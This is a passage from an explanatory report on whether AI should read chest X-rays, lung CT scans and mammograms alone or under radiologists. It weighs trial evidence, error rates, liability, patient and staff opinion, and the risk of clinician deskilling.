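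According to AJMC, the mock-juror experiment cannot predict real outcomes and may not generalise. The participants judged one emergency in which the harm followed quickly from the mistake. They were not asked whether an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference, which a patient would also have to prove in a lung cancer case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with each other, and most American malpractice claims end before they reach a jury.

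In England, a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury. The main question is whether a responsible body of clinicians would have accepted what the defendant did, so the answer will depend partly on what radiologists come to regard as normal practice with AI.

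## How much authority should clinicians keep?

The evidence favours giving AI authority one task at a time. In breast screening, a large randomised trial found that AI can replace one of two human readers for most women without missing more cancers. No randomised trial described here had AI report lung images without a human reader, so the case for allowing this rests on weaker studies.

### Three positions on who decides

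Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, comes close to saying that a clinician should decide every case. In a statement that Quinn reported in June 2026, he said AI should support doctors "rather than replacing the expert judgment that patients value and expect". The argument for this position is that nobody can test software in advance on every unusual patient. A radiologist can notice that an X-ray belongs to someone else, or that a clear image does not fit the patient's symptoms, and is accountable for the result. UK radiation rules currently enforce this view by requiring a human operator to sign every report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

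Under the radiology societies' joint statement, clinicians' authority would depend on the task and on the software's proven performance. Brady and colleagues do not rule out AI that works alone, but the software must meet stringent standards, hospitals must test it continuously and know how it fails, and staff must have a simple way to switch it off. This approach saves radiologists' attention for the images that need it, but the societies acknowledged in 2024 that monitoring tools were not yet mature. A hospital that relies on past results to detect errors will keep making them until it has enough data to notice.

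Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, wants AI to decide alone where it does better than people. He told a forum in March 2026 that, if regulators allowed it, "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace radiologists with AI* reports that two other hospital chiefs supported the idea. It quotes one of them, David Lubarsky, as calling the breast AI at Westchester Medical Center "actually better than human beings", but Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes that phrase to Katz. If the software is better, letting a person overrule it may make the results worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found across many fields.

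Under Katz's plan, AI would read each scan first, and radiologists would check every scan it called abnormal. This also divides authority by task, so the dispute with the radiology societies is over how much proof a hospital needs before software can clear a scan. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, thinks no such proof exists, and told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately cause harm and death.

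### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are the most likely place for AI to work alone in lung care, because many of them are normal and hospitals have long backlogs. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) tested the idea on 9,579 past X-rays from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. The software cleared 1,701, and radiologists agreed that 1,692 of those had no significant findings. The other nine showed four slightly enlarged hearts, four slightly cloudy areas and one small collection of fluid around a lung.

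That is a good safety record, but the software achieved it by clearing only 18% of the X-rays and leaving nearly two-thirds of the normal ones for radiologists. Nash and colleagues describe the same trade-off in other studies, where settings that caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays correctly identified only 28% to 67% of normal ones.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The table compares five of them with the Finnish study. The last three columns come from counts reported in the studies or reconstructed in the review.

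| Setting | X-rays | Share the AI cleared | Abnormal X-rays per 10,000 cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 8 | 3.8% |
| Several sites, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 10 | 33.3% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 499 | 2.4% |
| Primary care, Finland | 9,579 | 17.8% | 53 | 0.2% |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 203 | 8.0% |
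| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 769 | 0.9% |

The Indian system missed a third of all the abnormal X-rays. But only about 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal, so there were just 10 mistakes per 10,000 X-rays it cleared. By that measure alone, it looks about as safe as the Emirati system, which made 8. In Denmark, the software missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but mistakes made up a large share of the few X-rays it cleared because most of the patients had something wrong with them.

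Lubarsky's main evidence has the same problem. Lubarsky said that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result from Westchester's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Breast cancer is so rare among screened women that the AI could miss a substantial share of cancers and still have this error rate. The rate also depends on how long the hospital waits for missed cancers to appear. In the Swedish trial, about 18 in 10,000 women developed cancer between screenings after the standard reading by two radiologists. Westchester's lower rate could mean that its AI is excellent, that the women had a lower risk, or that the hospital followed them for less time.

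Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice. But the only large real-world study in their review is their own, and its figures look wrong. The software supposedly cleared 315,491 of 575,549 X-rays from the general population, missed 290 abnormal ones and raised no false alarms. That would mean 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The calculation probably counted every X-ray the software did not clear as truly abnormal. If only 1% were abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 95% instead of 99.9%.

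The Finnish study has a different limitation, because it treated the radiologists' agreed reading as the right answer. A cancer that both they and the software missed would count as a correct clearance. LungIMPACT, which followed patients until diagnosis, included 22 people with lung cancer whose X-rays were called abnormal by the signed report but not by the software. Software designed to clear X-rays would use a more cautious setting, but a hospital should know how many of those 22 cancers it would still miss.

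Hospitals first need to agree on what "normal" means. An X-ray that is normal in an older patient with chronic lung disease would be worrying in a healthy 25-year-old. After lung surgery, the software would have to distinguish expected changes from a complication. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to set the definition, and companies to disclose which definition they used.

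Checking the software also uses up some of the time it saves. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays it clears, since nobody would otherwise look at them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared X-rays is abnormal, they would have to read about 3,000 and find no mistakes. At a hospital with 50,000 chest X-rays a year, the software would clear about 8,900 at the Finnish rate, so reading 3,000 of them would use up about a third of the time saved.

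### AI as first reader in lung screening

In CT screening, an AI "first reader" selects the nodules that matter and the radiologist looks only at those. *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* (2022) says this arrangement reduces workload the most but demands the highest accuracy, because nobody searches for what the software misses. In programmes with two human readers, "first reader" can instead mean that AI replaces one person while the other still reads every image, which is much less risky.

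*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* analysed 990 first CT scans from women at high risk. The software missed or underrated a nodule on 29 scans that the study classed as positive or intermediate, giving it a sensitivity of 86%. None of the cancers that doctors treated during the study was on those scans. The software correctly cleared 489 scans, which could have reduced the radiologists' reading by 49%.

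When the researchers applied European criteria from 2025, all 29 disputed scans became negative because the newer rules no longer required follow-up for those nodules. A hospital that used the older rules would have sent home 29 women who, by its own standards, needed another scan. A pilot of this size also includes few cancers, so it is only mildly reassuring that none was missed.

The largest test of AI as one of two readers comes from chest X-ray screening in Japan. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) used records of 320,329 examinations and analysed 1,847 of the 2,882 that two human readers had marked as suspected lung cancer. Three AI models found between 62.5% and 77.3% of the abnormalities, while the human first readers had found 59.3%.

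This supports replacing the first human reader with AI, provided the second stays. It provides little evidence about letting the AI work alone. The analysis included only abnormalities that at least one human reader had caught, so the study cannot show how many cancers everyone missed. These abnormalities were only suspected cancers, and some will have been harmless.

### The Swedish mammography trial

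The strongest evidence for reducing human reading comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish trial mentioned earlier. Half of the 105,915 women had the usual reading by two radiologists. For the other half, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

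Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports earlier results in which radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, though its headline reverses the result for cancers between screenings. A 44% reduction implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms were each read by only one radiologist.

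The trial is good evidence that a second human reading adds little when the AI rates a mammogram low-risk. It did not test what the remaining radiologist adds, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The result is also hard to apply to lung screening in England, where a single named consultant is accountable for each report and there may be no second reading to remove.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms in organised screening with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's headline study, of German breast screening, tested a different mode, in which radiologists still read the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

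Vara credits the approval to a second system that monitors the first. It tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, and returns a clinic to full human reading if these measures go outside set limits. The company describes this as the continuous human oversight that the EU AI Act will require. Such a system can quickly detect that the software has begun to clear an unusual share of mammograms, but not that a particular cleared mammogram contained a cancer, which may not be found until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

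Studies of past mammograms suggest how many cancers more ambitious designs would miss. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian proposal in which radiologists would read only the riskier examinations. It could cut human reading by about 70% but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) modelled a more cautious design, in which AI replaces only the second reader for some women. One version saved 44% of the work but missed one cancer that routine screening had found, while another saved 37% and missed none.

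### What a human check adds

Suppose radiologists read 10,000 chest X-rays that software as good as the Finnish system would have cleared. About 53 would be abnormal. If the radiologists found 60% of these and raised false alarms on 2% of the normal X-rays (both rates are invented), they would catch 32 abnormalities and wrongly flag 199 normal X-rays. This would be worthwhile if several of the 32 were early lung cancers, but not if they were all slightly enlarged hearts. Hospitals therefore need to know what the software misses as well as how often.

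The case for a human check is much stronger when the software flags something. A setting cautious enough to clear X-rays safely also flags most of the normal ones, and without a radiologist many healthy people would get CT scans. Even Katz would keep radiologists for this task. But detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort the true findings from the false ones, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

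A human reader can also consider things the image doesn't show. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. An automatic "normal" report could falsely reassure the GP. This is a serious objection to clearing that patient's X-ray automatically, but not to clearing everyone's. The GP already knows about the smoking and weight loss, so a hospital could send such patients' X-rays straight to a radiologist. Nash and colleagues' proposed workflow would also let any clinician ask for a radiologist's opinion after an AI report.

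Accountability is harder to arrange. Under the instructions for most radiology AI, the clinician who uses it is responsible for the decision, which makes little sense if no clinician saw the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and Nash and colleagues found no established framework for deciding between them. Requiring a radiologist's signature gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but it does not make the reading more accurate. If accountability were the only obstacle to letting software clear X-rays on its own, a hospital or company could accept liability in writing beforehand.

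Because of the staff shortage, it is unrealistic to compare AI with a prompt, careful radiologist in every case. Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, a cautious AI report on the first day could be safer than a human one a month later. If AI cleared the normal X-rays, radiologists could also read the others sooner. However, LungIMPACT found that faster reports alone did not lead to faster lung cancer diagnosis, so a hospital would also have to put the time it saved into CT scans and clinics.

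The financial argument for replacing radiologists is weaker. Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, answered Katz at a conference in April 2026. Radiology staff account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, he said in AuntMinnie's *ARRS: Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*. Dismissing all of them would save less than $92 million a year, while the department expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Brunner also thinks the technology is not ready.

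### What patients and staff want

Patients and staff mostly want a person to make the decision with help from AI. Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026), in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, interviewed seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland, where hospitals had not yet adopted AI for lung cancer. Both groups were largely positive about AI and wanted human oversight and thorough quality checks. One person whose relative had died of lung cancer still wanted "ultimately, a human being to maybe look at". Participants disagreed about whether doctors should need a patient's explicit consent to use AI, and some members of the public were content to trust the clinician's decision.

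Only the clinicians worried about AI replacing staff. One radiographer feared that having a scan could one day be like using a passport photo booth, with a curtain and an automated voice. All 13 participants had volunteered after completing a survey on the same topic, so their views may not be typical.

For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), Steel, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 16 radiology staff in Glasgow before nine hospitals began using qXR, the program from LungIMPACT. They interviewed 14 of them again at least five months later, when the staff had experience with the software. They also spoke to eight patients, two of whom had lung cancer. Both groups saw the software as an aid and were reassured that it did not work on its own. One patient said that having no clinical input "would unnerve me".

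Some radiologists had more specific reasons for caution from their own experience. One had found several cancers that the software missed, and had not yet identified a group of patients for whom it could replace human reporting. Another had begun asking colleagues about X-rays of young people that she would have called normal if the AI had not flagged them. Patients also valued speed, and some had waited weeks to hear that their X-ray was normal. Their preference for a human reader might weaken if they had to choose between an AI report today and a radiologist's report next month.

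Nash and colleagues cite a Royal College of Radiologists survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Their reference is a 2023 article in an American journal, so the origin of these figures is unclear.

Patients who want a radiologist in charge do not always accept her decision to overrule the software. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine getting lung screening CT results. Some read about a 7 mm nodule that was probably harmless and needed another scan in six months. In two of the four versions, either the AI or the radiologist instead reported a suspicious 9 mm nodule that needed more tests immediately.

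| Version of the results | Agreement with the radiologist, from 1 to 6 | Chose what the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist only | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI agree | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advises more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advises less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% |

In a study by Madanay and colleagues, participants marked the radiologist down only when she recommended less testing than the AI. When she did, they also rated her as a worse doctor and were less willing to recommend her. The study did not include a disagreement between two radiologists, so people may have been reacting to any mention of a suspicious nodule, whoever reported it. More than a third wanted immediate tests even when the radiologist alone had advised waiting.

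In clinical practice, most AI findings that radiologists dispute are false alarms, so radiologists will often have to recommend less follow-up than the AI does. If patients can see both opinions, their reactions will add to the legal pressure on radiologists to order the extra scan. Clinicians can therefore keep full formal authority over the decision and still face pressure not to use it.

### If clinicians lose the skill to check

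Every plan that relies on a human check assumes that clinicians will still be able to read images well on their own after years of working with AI. To detect deskilling, the loss of that ability, researchers have to test clinicians without the AI after a period of regular use.

Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, and it concerned colonoscopy. In that study, published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared procedures performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648).

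The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not assign patients at random, and Sánchez notes that the patients, the season or a longer trend could have changed the result. Doctors may also have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the rest. Three months is too short to show whether the drop lasts or grows.

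No radiology study described here has measured the same thing. The nearest evidence is anecdotal, and suggests that AI may teach some people while making others less careful. One Glasgow radiologist had seen colleagues order CT scans based on the AI's report without studying the X-ray enough themselves. The radiologist blamed a lack of confidence from seeing fewer chest X-rays. But a radiographer at the same health board said the AI's marks encouraged staff to look at images more closely.

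If deskilling does occur in radiology, requiring a clinician to decide every case would not prevent it, because she would see the AI's answer each time. She would still sign the report, but she would become less able to catch the software's mistakes. Letting AI clear normal X-rays creates a different risk. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see mostly abnormal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never acquire it. The remaining cases would also be harder and more tiring.

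Even hospitals that give AI the most authority need skilled radiologists, because radiologists are the backup when the AI fails. A breast screening service might let AI clear 60 of every 100 mammograms and have one radiologist read each of the other 40. If the monitoring system detected a fault and the service returned to double reading, its radiologists would have 200 readings to do instead of 40, and they would need enough time and recent practice to do them well. Intensive care staff likewise need time and recent practice to take over when a closed-loop ventilator fails.

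Nash and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen normal X-rays to radiologists' lists and having trainees report some of those the AI has cleared. The hospital could use the X-rays it needs for its audit. If the radiologists read them without knowing the AI's result, the 3,000 readings a year would test the software and maintain the skills of the people who may have to take over from it.
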